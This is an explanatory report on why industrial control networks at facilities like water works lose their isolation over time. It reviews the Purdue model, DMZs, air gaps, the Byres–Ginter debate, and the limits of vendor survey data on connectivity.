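# Why network isolation decays over a facility's operating life

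## What does it mean for a facility's network to be isolated?

Network isolation means keeping the computers that run a physical facility out of reach of other networks, especially the internet. Data can enter or leave an isolated network only by paths that somebody deliberately approved. Operators of power stations, water works and factories traditionally relied on this separation as their main protection against intruders. Isolation decay occurs when a network gradually gains connections, or existing ones are loosened, leaving it less isolated than its owners believe or intended. A plant designed with a single path out of the control room may have several fifteen years later, including some that aren't shown on any drawing.

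This report concerns operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar definition, which covers programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. It includes building automation and door-access systems as well as industrial plant. The wording is almost identical in the latest final edition of NIST's guide, from September 2023, and in the draft of a fourth revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), released on September 21, 2026, with comments due by November 30. The draft makes larger changes elsewhere. Its introduction to OT sectors now covers water and wastewater systems, freight rail, ships and the convergence of industrial devices with cloud services, and its advice on network architecture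 now applies "zero trust" principles, under which a system keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the boundary.

### From the sensor to the operator's screen

A water works might draw water from a river, filter it, dose it with chlorine and pump it to a town. Just past the dosing point, a sensor measures the chlorine level. The reading goes by wire to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, which compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The new dose changes the next reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST calls this closed-loop control because the output affects the input. In open-loop control, established settings determine the output, and in manual mode, people control it.

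Operators follow the process from a control room on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI), which displays the readings and accepts new setpoints. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to rewrite the PLC's program. Pumping stations some miles away report to the same control room by radio, and a system that supervises scattered sites like this is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The network that carries all this traffic inside the works is the control network.

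None of this needs a connection outside the facility. The PLC can hold the chlorine steady with every external cable unplugged, which makes isolation practical. Closed networks also encouraged lax authorisation of commands. ICS-CERT's *Improving Industrial Control System Cybersecurity with Defense-in-Depth Strategies* (2016), a guide from a team at the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how most traffic on the older networks required little authorisation because only authorised operators had access to the system. An intruder who gets onto such a network can therefore often do whatever an operator can.

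The water works also has a business network, which carries email and billing and usually connects to the internet. Most questions about isolation concern the boundary between these two networks.

### The Purdue model and the DMZ

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe where things sit. It is a reference layout that sorts plant systems into levels, from physical equipment at the bottom to business systems at the top. ICS-CERT's version, applied to the water works, looks like this:

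| Level | What belongs there | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enterprise network, with links to the internet and other sites | The water company's head-office network |
| 4 | Business systems of the site | Email, billing, maintenance planning |
| DMZ | Buffer between business and control | A copy of plant data for office staff; a server for remote log-in |
| 3 | Site-wide operations and control | Control-room servers, the engineering workstation, the historian (a database of time-stamped plant measurements) |
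| 2 | Control of one area | The operator screen beside the chlorine dosing plant |
| 1 | Controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | The chlorine sensor and the dosing pump |

ICS-CERT groups the levels into security zones and advises plant owners to treat everything at Levels 4 and 5 as untrusted. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques and defences, recommends the same kind of division and cites the industrial standard IEC 62443. Under that standard, owners group systems of equal security level into a zone and restrict data entering or leaving it to a controlled channel, called a conduit.

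The Purdue model is a limited guide to isolation. A Swedish practitioner's newsletter, OT-Säkerhet (2026), denies that it is a security architecture at all. Its levels describe where equipment belongs in a hierarchy, but they don't block traffic. If a contractor fits a cellular modem to a pumping station's PLC, data can move between Level 1 and the internet without passing through any level in between, and the control-room's network diagram won't show the new connection.

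The DMZ (short for "demilitarized zone") is the part of the layout that restricts traffic. It is a buffer network between the control and business networks, and all traffic between them should pass through it. ICS-CERT describes a design built around a firewall, a device that passes or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. The firewall has at least three connections, one each to the business network, the control network and the DMZ. If the billing manager wants yesterday's pumping volumes, a server on the control network pushes a copy to a server in the DMZ, and the manager's computer collects it from there. Every path ends in the DMZ, so no message travels straight from an office computer to a controller. Staff and vendors who log in remotely go through a "jump server" in the DMZ, which checks their identity first.

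### Grades of isolation, and what still crosses

The air gap is the strictest grade of isolation and the only one in which the network has no wired or wireless link to any other. People still move data in and out by copying it to a USB drive or similar device and carrying it across, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. The water works could hardly avoid this, since its PLCs need new programs from time to time, its operator screens need software patches, and the vendor's engineer arrives with a laptop. ICS-CERT advises that computers used for programming PLCs should never leave the control-system area, which a visiting engineer's laptop necessarily does.

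Any of these items can carry malicious software. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15%. The category covered USB drives, engineering laptops and media supplied by vendors. The figure covers both air-gapped plants and plants that only divide their networks, and it relies on self-reports, so it doesn't show how often air gaps fail. It is stronger evidence that practitioners still worry about hand-carried media as a way in.

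A one-way gateway, the next grade down, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If the water works installed one pointing outwards, office staff could see live readings, but an attacker on the business network could not send commands back along that link, even with a stolen password. People could still carry removable media across, as they can with an air gap. NIST lists one-way gateways, like firewalls, as a means of logical separation, and tells owners to consider separately where a system may need physical separation. By that classification, a plant behind a one-way gateway is still connected, even though the connection is tightly restricted.

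A firewall and a DMZ let traffic cross in both directions, within the limits of the firewall's rules. According to ICS-CERT, the main risk is that an attacker will take over a computer in the DMZ and then exploit the traffic that the rules already allow between the DMZ and the control network. It recommends patching the DMZ's servers diligently and writing the rules so that only devices on the control network can open a connection. A compromised server can then reply to those devices but cannot contact them first. Remote log-in weakens this protection further, because an intruder may steal an employee's credentials at home, or an infected home computer may connect over an encrypted link that the firewall allows.

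A firewall alone puts only one set of rules between the office and control networks. An office computer can exchange messages directly with a control-room server wherever a rule allows it, and a single infected machine in the billing department may be enough to reach the control network. ICS-CERT calls designs without a DMZ "marginally acceptable" and says owners should deploy them only with extreme care. Networks joined by ordinary routers and switches, with no filtering, fall below that standard, as do controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. In the SANS survey, 44% named internet-reachable devices as an initial way in, compared with 33% in 2025.

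An attacker can also do harm through an approved connection. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives the example of an engineering workstation, which must sometimes reprogram a controller. If an attacker controls the workstation, the firewall correctly allows the authorised connection, but its rules can't determine whether the requested change is legitimate. This is part of the case for zero trust in OT. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led a joint guide to zero trust in OT, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that the agencies favour designing systems on the assumption that an intruder is already inside. They still recommend dividing the network. In this view, isolation is one protection among several, so losing it does not remove all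 protection, though many older plants have few of the others.

### Three forms of isolation decay

A plant can become less isolated without any decay. If the owners of the water works review the risks, replace an air gap with a firewall and a DMZ, and record the decision, they have knowingly moved down a grade. NIST describes a similar change in safety systems, the separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when readings pass a danger threshold. Designers historically air-gapped these systems from the rest of the control system, but some modern products exchange data with it by design. A buyer may regret choosing such a product, but the reduction in isolation was still deliberate. Isolation has decayed only if the network differs from the one its owners believe they have, or meant to have.

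The difference can arise in three ways. Somebody may add a new link, as with the modem at the pumping station. Somebody may loosen an approved link. The firewall at the water works originally let one server send one kind of message to the DMZ. Then an engineer chasing a fault at night widened the rule to admit any traffic, the fault disappeared, and the wide rule stayed. Or a link may remain after it is no longer needed. The firm that installed the new filters needed remote log-in for six months of commissioning, and four years later the account still works.

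These call for different kinds of search. An added link is missing from the drawings, and a network scan may miss it too, since a scan detects only what is connected and switched on at that moment. ICS-CERT therefore advises owners to walk the site and take a physical inventory as well. A loosened link is on the drawings and looks correct there, so someone can find it only by reading the firewall rules. The leftover account is harder to classify as a fault, because nothing about the network has changed and the files may contain a signed approval. The reason for the approval has lapsed, but no scan can detect that, so somebody has to find out whether anyone still needs the link. MITRE recommends a periodic inventory of internet-accessible devices to check whether it differs from what the owner expects, which is sound advice but depends on a reliable record of what to expect.

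### Why the length of a plant's life matters

NIST says office computing components typically last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. ICS-CERT says office technology is supported for two to three years and OT for 10 to 20. Both sets of figures are rules of thumb rather than measurements. On NIST's numbers, a controller that the water works keeps for 15 years will outlast three to five generations of office equipment. NIST also observes that owners improve, expand or update an existing OT system much more often than they design a new one, so the works as a whole lasts longer than any controller in it.

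When systems on the office side are replaced, someone may have to edit the firewall rules at the boundary, because a new billing server has a different network address or a new version of the reporting software requires a different kind of connection. Each edit can allow more traffic than necessary or leave an old connection open. Over the life of one controller, people who never met may make a great many of these edits.

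Meanwhile, the equipment behind the boundary grows harder to defend. Plant owners cannot patch it at will. According to NIST, both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly, owners often need to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and many systems run on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Older devices may lack encryption, password protection or error logging, and an owner who installs third-party security software without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support. Such a plant therefore depends most on isolation in its later years, after isolation has had the longest time to decay. A controller without logs also gives no sign that an unfamiliar machine has begun to contact it.

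New equipment removes some of these weaknesses but makes a control network much easier to connect to an office network. NIST describes how cheap, widely available Ethernet, internet-protocol and wireless devices are replacing the older proprietary technology. This is part of IT/OT convergence, the adoption of office computing technology in control systems and the joining of control and office networks. Connecting a proprietary control network to the office once took special equipment and someone who understood both networks, but when both use Ethernet, it can take just a cable and a free socket.

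## Do networks lose their isolation over time, or were they never isolated?

The ease of wiring a connection doesn't prove that control networks started out separate. If the water works had an office link on its first day of operation, an inspector who finds the link fifteen years later has not found evidence of decay. Practitioners have disagreed about this history since at least 2011. Some say control networks were never truly isolated, some say they were isolated at first but gradually lost that isolation, and some say owners can still have isolation if they install the right hardware.

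### The dispute over the air gap

Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, argued in 2013 that true air gaps did not exist in industrial control, apart from trivial cases such as his home thermostat and perhaps some extremely dangerous ones such as nuclear reactor controls. As part of his evidence, he pointed out that Siemens advised owners of one of its PLC lines in 2011 to consider an air gap, then removed the advice from all its advisories a few months later. He also challenged readers to find an air gap in any major vendor's engineering guide. This is fair evidence that vendors had stopped recommending air gaps, but it doesn't show how many plants had one, or used to.

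Byres's better argument is that cutting a link leads people to create substitute paths, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. Suppose the manager of the water works disconnects the control network from the office. New PLC logic, software updates and improved recipes still have to reach the control room. An engineer may copy them to a USB drive, which is how the Stuxnet malware spread, or bring in a laptop that turns out to be infected. The engineer may instead install a modem, the route by which the Slammer worm entered a number of control systems.

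If he is right, a plant's need for outside data largely determines how many ways there are into its network, whatever the network diagram shows. The rise in removable media as a reported entry point, which Help Net Security took from the SANS survey, fits this prediction but can't confirm it, because the survey doesn't compare plants that cut their links with plants that kept them.

Byres also counted a USB drive as a connection to the outside world. By that standard no working plant has ever been isolated, so none can lose its isolation. A looser standard treats a plant as isolated if every path into it is approved. A plant that admits USB drives under an approved procedure meets this standard until an engineer fits a modem without approval.

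By contrast, consultants at the industrial security company Dragos recall in *OT Cybersecurity Insights from the Frontlines* (2023) that OT used to be completely segregated from other networks, and say they increasingly find plants that people reach through the office network. Stefan Woronka, then Siemens' director of industrial security services, combined the two accounts. He told owners to forget "the myth of the air gap" but added that the completely isolated control system "is history", which implies that it once existed.

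In *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), Andrew Ginter recalls that most process industries connected their real-time systems to business planning software in the mid-1990s. His recollection supports the idea that separation was once common. But the owners he describes connected their plants on purpose, because it saved them money, so his account is not one of decay.

Ginter wrote his article in response to a post in which Byres called protection by air gaps the leading myth of industrial security. Ginter had recently joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which makes one-way gateways, and he argued that such gateways keep the main benefits of an air gap while letting plant data out. Byres also had a commercial interest, having helped develop the Tofino industrial firewalls. Ginter recommended Tofino firewalls for links that have to carry traffic both ways, such as those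 between control computers and PLCs that exchange readings and commands every few seconds.

Ginter rejected the argument that a plant may as well install a firewall because software updates must get in anyway. He reasoned that a one-way gateway protects a plant completely from outside network attacks except during the short periods when someone brings updates in. He thought this was better than a firewall's slightly imperfect protection all the time. His argument depends on staff carrying updates in rarely and carefully, which Byres doubted. Ginter advocated lasting isolation, but he warned that sites with air gaps or gateways must watch for new connections that people add through the perimeter, deliberately or by accident.

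The disagreement is partly about words, since neither man thought a modern plant could do without outside data. But they contradicted each other on at least one fact. Byres doubted that water systems, among others, were air-gapped, while Ginter said the water sector still routinely used air gaps, and neither gave a count.

### What assessors have found

Byres quoted Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, on the results of hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies. McGurk said the assessors never found the operations network separated from the company's business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

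These numbers make it hard to believe that separation was normal at the companies McGurk's colleagues visited, but they are much weaker evidence of when the connections were made. A company with 11 connections may have opened with all 11, or opened with one and added another every year or two. McGurk's statement also leaves "direct connection" undefined, so the totals may include carefully filtered links through a DMZ as well as unfiltered cables. The extreme cases most strongly suggest gradual growth, since it is difficult to imagine anyone planning 250 connections as a whole. Even so, a large company might reach that number by building a few connections into each of many sites from the start.

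Penetration testers, whom owners hire to attempt break-ins, report much the same thing. John Strand, owner of the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, told SC Media (*Just 13% of network segments are OT-only, says Forescout Research*) that the vast majority of networks described to him as air-gapped were not. He had consistently seen real air gaps only in classified environments. Strand, Byres and Ginter were each generalising from the sites they worked on, and they named different exceptions. Byres named nuclear reactors, and Ginter's much longer list included water works and safety systems.

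Strand was commenting on a study that Forescout, a network security vendor, released in September 2026. Forescout analysed 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations, with 2.5 million devices in total. A segment is a section of a network whose devices can usually reach one another without passing through a firewall. Of the segments with any OT devices, only 13% contained OT devices alone. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) described these segments as isolated in its headline, and an industry commentator in SC Media likewise called them "genuinely isolated".

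Forescout's figure measures the mix of devices in a segment, not its isolation. At the water works, a segment containing only PLCs would fall within the 13% even if one of them had a cellular modem, while a segment that also held an ordinary Windows workstation could fall outside it even if no cable left the building. Mixed segments are still a weakness, because an intruder who takes over a camera or an office computer can directly attack a controller in the same segment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* reports that only 2% of segments with internet-connected cameras held cameras alone, and that the cameras typically shared segments with workstations and servers. Forescout advises owners to watch for "segmentation drift" as people add devices and business needs change. That is a reasonable description of decay, but a single count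 of segments can't show whether they became mixed over time or started that way.

Occasionally, the type of device on a network shows that it was added later. Claroty, another security vendor, searched for consumer gadgets among more than 45 million devices at over 30,000 critical infrastructure sites. Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports that Claroty found 963 game consoles at industrial sites, 89.5% of them on production networks. Hospitals had far more consoles, 14,624, but had most likely bought them for their patients. Claroty also counted 3,425 Teslas across all the sites, almost none of them on a separate guest network. Employees connect their cars to the company's Wi-Fi to download updates. Engineers don't design factory networks around game consoles or employees' cars, so somebody must have added these later. This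 is better evidence of gradual accretion than most surveys offer, though it covers a small number of devices, and what Claroty calls a "production network" isn't necessarily the control network.

Assessors also describe owners who are wrong about what their networks contain or connect to. Xu Zou, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says in *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (Help Net Security, 2026) that many organisations still treat OT as "an air-gapped island". *ICS Cybersecurity Year in Review 2020* (Dragos, 2021) describes a similar mistake after investigators revealed in December 2020 that attackers had tampered with Orion, SolarWinds' network-management software. Many organisations wrongly believed they were unaffected. Some plant staff had bought SolarWinds software themselves, and their organisations did not know it was there. More often, a supplier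 or contractor had installed it under another name, or the supplier ran it on its own network and connected to the plant over a maintenance link. Dragos knew of at least two global equipment makers that used the compromised software across such links, including links to sites with turbine controls.

An owner's mistaken belief that a network is isolated doesn't prove that its isolation decayed, because the network may never have been isolated. For example, the turbine supplier may have installed its maintenance link before the plant opened without anyone telling the operators.

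### Dragos's figures from 2019 to 2023

Dragos has published statistics from its client work every year, and its figures on outside connections appear at first to show a decline. Dragos' *2019 ICS Year in Review* reports that 100% of organisations had routable connections into their operational environments, meaning connections through which ordinary network traffic can enter. For 2020, Dragos reported 88% for a broader finding on poor segmentation that included external connections. Dragos' *2021 Industrial Cybersecurity Year In Review Summary* reports external connections in 70% of engagements, and Dragos reported 53% for 2022. *The 2023 Year In Review*, by Costa, Evans-Davies and colleagues, gives 20% for 2023.

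| Year | Share | What Dragos counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% | Routable network connections into the operational environment | Organisations |
| 2020 | 88% | Improper segmentation, including weak division between IT and OT, permissive firewall rules and externally routable connections | Service engagements |
| 2021 | 70% | External connections to the OT network from equipment makers, IT networks or the internet | Service engagements |
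| 2022 | 53% | Anything communicating beyond a pre-defined security perimeter, or any communication from a remote location outside the company | Customer engagements |
| 2023 | 20% | Anything communicating beyond a pre-defined security perimeter | Assessment reports |

The numbers fall throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decay in isolation. Taken at face value, they would mean that four-fifths of Dragos's clients had disconnected their plants in four years. That is hard to believe, and the definitions suggest a more ordinary explanation.

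The 2019 figure counts every organisation with a routable connection, so the water works would be included even if its only link ran through a well-kept firewall and DMZ. By 2022 Dragos was reporting something closer to a security fault. It noted that employees, equipment makers and vendors very commonly have outside connections for their work. It suggested that the drop from 70% to 53% was partly due to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in, such as a code on a phone. This makes a connection safer but doesn't remove it. If better log-ins reduced the number of findings, the consultants were judging how well clients protected their connections as well as whether they had any.

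The share of reports with a connection finding also depends on the kind of work consultants do. Dragos's *OT Cybersecurity The 2023 Year in Review* (2024) describes a shift towards tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to an imagined attack. The number of these exercises doubled between 2022 and 2023. Consultants have little chance of discovering a forgotten modem during a tabletop exercise, so if the total includes reports on these exercises, the share would fall even if no plant changed. Default passwords were also found more often by some methods than others. Dragos's testers found them in 43% of penetration tests in 2023, while its consultants found them in only 4% of architecture reviews. Dragos concluded that system owners are often unaware of these passwords. Architecture reviews could easily miss connections for the same reason, since a reviewer who works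 from drawings and interviews depends on what the owner knows.

The mix of clients can also affect each year's total. In Dragos' *ICS/OT Cybersecurity Year in Review 2021 Executive Summary*, 77% of oil and gas architectures and 100% of food and beverage architectures had external connections to OT, compared with 70% for all engagements that year. If Dragos counted them in the same way, its other clients must have had a rate below 70%, and a year with more food companies and fewer of those others would push up the total. The 2023 segmentation results also vary by industry. Costa and colleagues found problems in 28% of engagements overall but in 58% of those at manufacturers.

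Some of the fall may be real. Dragos saw fewer external connections among regulated clients in 2022, a year in which the US government issued new security directives for pipelines and railways. The segmentation findings also fell, from 88% in 2020 to 77%, 50% and then 28%. But those percentages share most of the same weaknesses, and the summaries for 2019, 2022 and 2023 omit the number of engagements they cover. For 2025, SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes weak segmentation and implicit trust as structural weaknesses that remain widespread, but gives no comparable percentage. The series is therefore poor evidence that isolation decays, and only slightly better evidence that it recovers.

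### Why a snapshot cannot show decay

The findings from Dragos and McGurk both come from plants whose owners let assessors in, and those owners aren't typical. Some call for help after a break-in. Dragos's 2019 summary draws on incident response as well as routine assessments, and in 66% of the incident cases attackers had entered the control network directly from the internet. A company just attacked this way is more likely than most to have an exposed connection. Other companies invite assessors because they take security seriously or because a regulator expects it, and their networks may be better than average. The two groups bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody outside the firm can tell by how much.

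The firms that produce these counts also sell security products and services. Forescout and Claroty sell products that find devices on networks, and Dragos sells monitoring and consulting. Their counts may still be accurate, and few others have access to so many plants. But a vendor chooses what to count and which percentage to put in the headline, and a low number for "OT-only" segments helps sales more than a careful account of which segments have a path out.

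Comparing plants of different ages cannot by itself show that isolation decays. Suppose that, in a survey, twenty-year-old plants have six outside connections and two-year-old plants have two. The older plants may have gained connections over time, or they may have had six from the start because engineers routinely built plants that way twenty years ago and design has since improved.

The reverse can happen in a series of surveys. An industry might start with 100 plants that have two connections each. Every year, owners close ten of these plants and open ten new ones that have eight connections each from the first day. After five years, half the plants are new and the average has risen from two connections to five, yet no plant has gained a connection. A survey of the whole industry would correctly show a steep loss of isolation, but all of it would come from new plants replacing old ones.

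Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, compared internet scans for exposed operational technology (OT) from 2023 and 2024. According to Help Net Security, the scans recorded over 110 million observations of exposed OT devices in 2024, up 138% from 2023. From these the researchers identified about 19.6 million distinct devices and services, up 332%, at 1.77 million internet addresses, up 41.6%. Palo Alto Networks announced the research in *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) and described the exposure as rapidly expanding.

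The three growth rates differ too much to all measure the same thing. Calculating from the percentages gives roughly 3.6 identified devices and services per address in 2023 and about 11 in 2024. Owners may have put three times as much equipment behind each address, but the scanner may also have become better at identifying equipment. The growth in addresses is the most conservative of the three figures, and even that is large for a single year.

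The scans show that more OT was reachable from the internet in 2024 than in 2023, but they can't show that any one plant became less isolated. A new pumping station connected to the internet on opening day adds to the total in the same way as a forty-year-old one that gets a modem. Several of the most common products in the scans were for building management, including heating and ventilation, so much of the growth may have happened in offices and shopping centres. The scans also can't detect a link between a control network and an office network unless something on it can also be reached from the internet.

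### Following the same networks over time

Researchers can only see decay by examining the same network repeatedly. The closest published studies are of university networks. Kim and colleagues (2011) examined five years of configuration files from the routers, switches and firewalls of two campus networks. These files hold the settings that tell each device which traffic to carry. The campus engineers had kept every version, so the researchers could see when somebody added, changed or deleted a setting instead of inferring the history from the final state. Plonka and Tack (2009) had earlier studied a campus network's configuration files much as software engineers study successive versions of a program.

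This method avoids several problems with surveys. It compares a network with its own past, so differences between old and new plants don't matter, and a researcher can apply the same definition to every year. At the water works, it could show how many of the firewall rules that let traffic into the control network today were there at the start and how many somebody added later.

Neither study addressed that question, and a campus is an imperfect stand-in for a plant. Universities build networks to connect thousands of people to the internet, so there is no original isolation to lose. Campus engineers also have constant reason to change settings, because students and staff come and go every year and new buildings open, while a control network may run for months without an alteration. Engineers who archive every version of a configuration are unusually orderly, and a plant without such an archive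 may be the one where connections accumulate unnoticed. Even a complete archive of firewall configurations would show a loosened rule but not a modem that a contractor plugs straight into a PLC. The two studies are good evidence that researchers can reconstruct a network's history, but weak evidence about how fast a plant's isolation would decay.

A direct test would apply the same approach to plants. Investigators would draw a random sample from a regulator's register instead of a vendor's client list, and would include plants that had just opened. Before anyone inspected a site, its owners would list every path they believed led into or out of the network. Investigators would then read the firewall rules, scan the network, check the remote log-in accounts and walk the site. They would return every year or two for at least a decade and use the same definitions each time. For each path, they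 would record when it appeared, who approved it, whether anyone still needed it, and when it closed. Closures matter as much as openings because a plant that opens five temporary links and closes all five has not lost its isolation.

The sample would need plants of different ages, because some events affect all plants in the same year. Dragos describes how companies sent even industrial staff home during the pandemic in 2020 and added connections to their plants so that people could work remotely. Investigators who studied only plants that opened in 2015 would see a jump in connections in the fifth year and might attribute it to age. With plants from several decades, they could see whether the jump came at a certain age or in a certain year.

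Old records could shorten the wait for an answer. Many plants should have backups of their firewall settings, purchase orders for modems, contracts for remote support and drawings from commissioning, which investigators could use to date many of today's connections. The records would miss links that were added and removed without paperwork, and the best-documented plants would probably be the best-run ones.

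If Byres is right, investigators will find several ways into new plants on the first visit, and more USB drives, laptops and modems on the next visit to plants that cut their network links. If isolation erodes, new plants will closely match their owners' lists of connections, and older plants will differ from them a little more at each inspection. Ginter's position would gain support if plants with one-way gateways stayed close to their lists for ten years while comparable plants with firewalls did not, and lose support if investigators kept finding new connections around gateways that still worked perfectly.

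## Why did plant data start flowing to the business network?

Plant owners connected control networks to their offices mainly because people outside the control room wanted the measurements and because shared equipment was cheaper. They seem to have given up isolation through a series of small decisions about operator screens, cables and reports, rather than a single one. Most of these decisions were sensible given what people knew at the time.

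### From serial lines to shared cables

Carhart, who responds to attacks on industrial systems, describes this history in *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected* (2026). Until 15 or 20 years ago, a plant's vendor typically engineered the whole control system, including the communication protocols and the software inside each device. The vendor also installed the system, trained the technicians and supplied the spare parts. Most devices communicated over serial lines, simple cables that usually join a few fixed machines. Carhart says many of these systems were effectively air-gapped. At the water works, a serial line from the PLC would have ended at the operator's screen, and an office computer could not have joined it.

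The arrangement was expensive and slow. If the operator's screen failed, the plant needed the vendor's own part and a technician who knew that vendor's system. Engineers and managers saw that office computing had become cheap, and began running operator screens on Windows PCs and sending the old serial messages inside ordinary Ethernet traffic. The plant could then buy a replacement PC almost anywhere and hire people who already understood it. Attackers also understood Windows PCs, but Carhart counts this first change only as a loss of obscurity. A control network of Windows PCs could still have no link to the outside.

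Vendors also began installing nearly identical systems everywhere, again to save money. According to Carhart, network maps and addresses can look very similar at plants in different industries and countries. A technician can therefore support many sites, but an attacker who has learned one can also reuse much of that work at the next.

Carhart dates the start of convergence to between about 2006 and 2011, which is too late for many plants. Henderson's *Securing Process Control/SCADA Systems* (2004) describes the move to Windows and standard protocols as having already happened. Boyes and Weiss's *Protecting Our Cyber Infrastructure* (2008) describes a 20-year trend towards interconnection, including links between control systems and business networks. RedSeal's *Purdue 2.0* dates the Purdue model to 1992 and says companies used it to map data flows in computer-integrated manufacturing, so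 some engineers were planning for such flows by then. Ginter's recollection of links to business planning software in the mid-1990s fits these earlier dates. Convergence may have become widespread in Carhart's period, but the first owners moved at least a decade sooner.

Henderson describes a real control system that its designers meant to stand alone. By the time he described it, a network switch connected it directly to the company's office network. He lists four reasons. Support staff wanted to administer the control system from their office desks, and managers increasingly wanted real-time data for their decisions. The company saved money by using "spare" office network equipment. The control network also predated the office network, which may explain why nobody had designed a boundary between them.

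Suppose the owners of the water works add a filter building at the far end of the site. The IT department has already laid a cable there for telephones and email, and it has unused capacity. A second cable for the PLCs would require another trench across the site and wouldn't make the filters run any better. Carhart reports that some companies with flat networks, meaning networks with few or no internal divisions, plugged industrial and building controls into whatever cabling they had. Responders still find this in industries with low profit margins, especially manufacturing.

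Henderson's system had to be available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Two servers each ran the full control program, and the standby checked every five seconds that the main one was still working. The system also had duplicate power supplies, 12 hours of battery power and a diesel generator. But it had no antivirus software, because the vendor had approved none and the warranty prohibited installing third-party programs. The designers had prepared for broken equipment and power cuts, which were the most likely threats to a system with no outside connections. Once the system was linked to the office network, it was also exposed to infected email attachments, and the design included no protection against them.

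Ethernet also introduced a problem that separate serial lines don't have. Excessive traffic from one device can disable others on the same network, even without an office link or an intruder. Boyes and Weiss describe how operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down Unit 3 in August 2006 after both of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor failed. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, concluded that excessive traffic on the plant's control network had disabled the pump controllers. It could not establish whether a PLC that also failed had caused the traffic or been disabled by it.

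### The DMZ as a compromise

The industry's better-regarded solution was the DMZ, which engineers often call Level 3.5. Software Toolbox's *What is Purdue Model* says practitioners added it to the original Purdue model to deal with direct connections between office and plant. According to a Packt textbook, its main advantage is that if an intruder takes over a machine in the DMZ, the owner can shut down the whole DMZ and production can continue. This works only if production doesn't depend on anything in the DMZ.

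Henderson describes how his team arrived at this design under ordinary pressures. They asked who used data from the control system and how recent it had to be. Control-room operators needed every reading within five seconds. Planners and managers also asked for "real-time data" but were satisfied with readings up to a minute old. The team found only two reasons to connect the networks: managers wanted the data, and control engineers wanted to do administrative work from the office and from home.

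The team thought a full internet-style firewall would be a "sledge hammer to crack a nut" and might cost too much. They chose a small-office firewall that still let them put a buffer network, or DMZ, between the two sides. Because managers could wait one minute for data rather than five seconds, they could read it from a database in the buffer instead of reaching the control system. Carhart points out, though, that a DMZ still leaves the plant with some connectivity. Owners who adopted one had accepted that the office would have plant data and were now managing how it got there.

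### How a historian collects and serves data

The database in Henderson's buffer network was a historian. At the water works, the PLC would hold the latest chlorine reading in memory and overwrite it when the next one arrived. Each measurement has a name, called a tag. A program called a collector would read the tag, perhaps once a second, and pass the value to the historian.

PLCs from different makers use different protocols, so engineers usually put a translating program between the PLC and the collector. OPC has long been the common standard for this. Its older form relies on Microsoft's system for letting programs on different computers call one another. The historian timestamps each reading and usually marks whether the sensor was working properly.

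If the works collects 500 tags once a second, it takes in 43.2 million readings a day. Historians therefore commonly discard a reading that differs from the last stored one by less than a set margin. The historian may store only a few chlorine readings on a night when the level stays flat, but it stores many during a sudden drop. It files them by time, so an engineer can later look up the chlorine level on a particular morning and compare it with the speed of the dosing pump.

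The historian then sends new entries to the copy in the DMZ that serves office staff. If the link fails, a well-configured historian holds the entries and sends them when the link returns. A report server may query the copy every morning for the previous day's pumping total. The website OT ICS Monitor recommends this arrangement. Henderson's team instead moved the historian itself into the DMZ and had the control network push data to it, which was simpler because they had only one database to maintain. But if operators come to rely on that database for past trends, the owner can't shut down the DMZ without cutting off the control room's access to them.

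### Why each user adds a connection

Software Toolbox lists scheduling, inventory and reporting among the business uses of plant data, and says that integration at this level is where security exposure most commonly arises. Four departments at the water works might make these requests:

| User | Data wanted | How recent | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | Tank levels, pump flows | One minute | A planning server that reads the historian copy, and perhaps a way to send pumping targets back |
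| Billing | Volume sold to a neighbouring town | One day | A scheduled file transfer to the billing server |
| Maintenance | Running hours and vibration of each pump | One day | A link to the software that issues repair orders, and new tags for vibration |
| Emissions and water-quality reporting | Generator exhaust, chlorine records | One hour | A report server with a route to the regulator's website |

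All four departments could read from the same copy in the DMZ. But each runs its own software on its own server, so each needs its own account and a firewall rule that lets its server reach the copy. These additions affect only the office side of the DMZ. The boundary with the control network changes when a department wants data the copy doesn't hold. If the historian has never collected pump vibration, for example, an engineer has to install sensors and connect them.

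Production planning creates the most difficult request because its users eventually want to send data into the plant. Carhart describes manufacturers that match their output to demand by the minute or even the millisecond. This requires sending information about demand to the equipment, so a connection first used to view tank levels starts to carry instructions too.

Vendors encouraged the demand for plant data. Byres (2011), in *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale*, points out that control-system companies advertised "total plant integration" with business planning software while Siemens was still suggesting air gaps. A buyer could hardly integrate systems this way and keep an air gap. Vendors' monitoring services and cloud software have since added to the demand.

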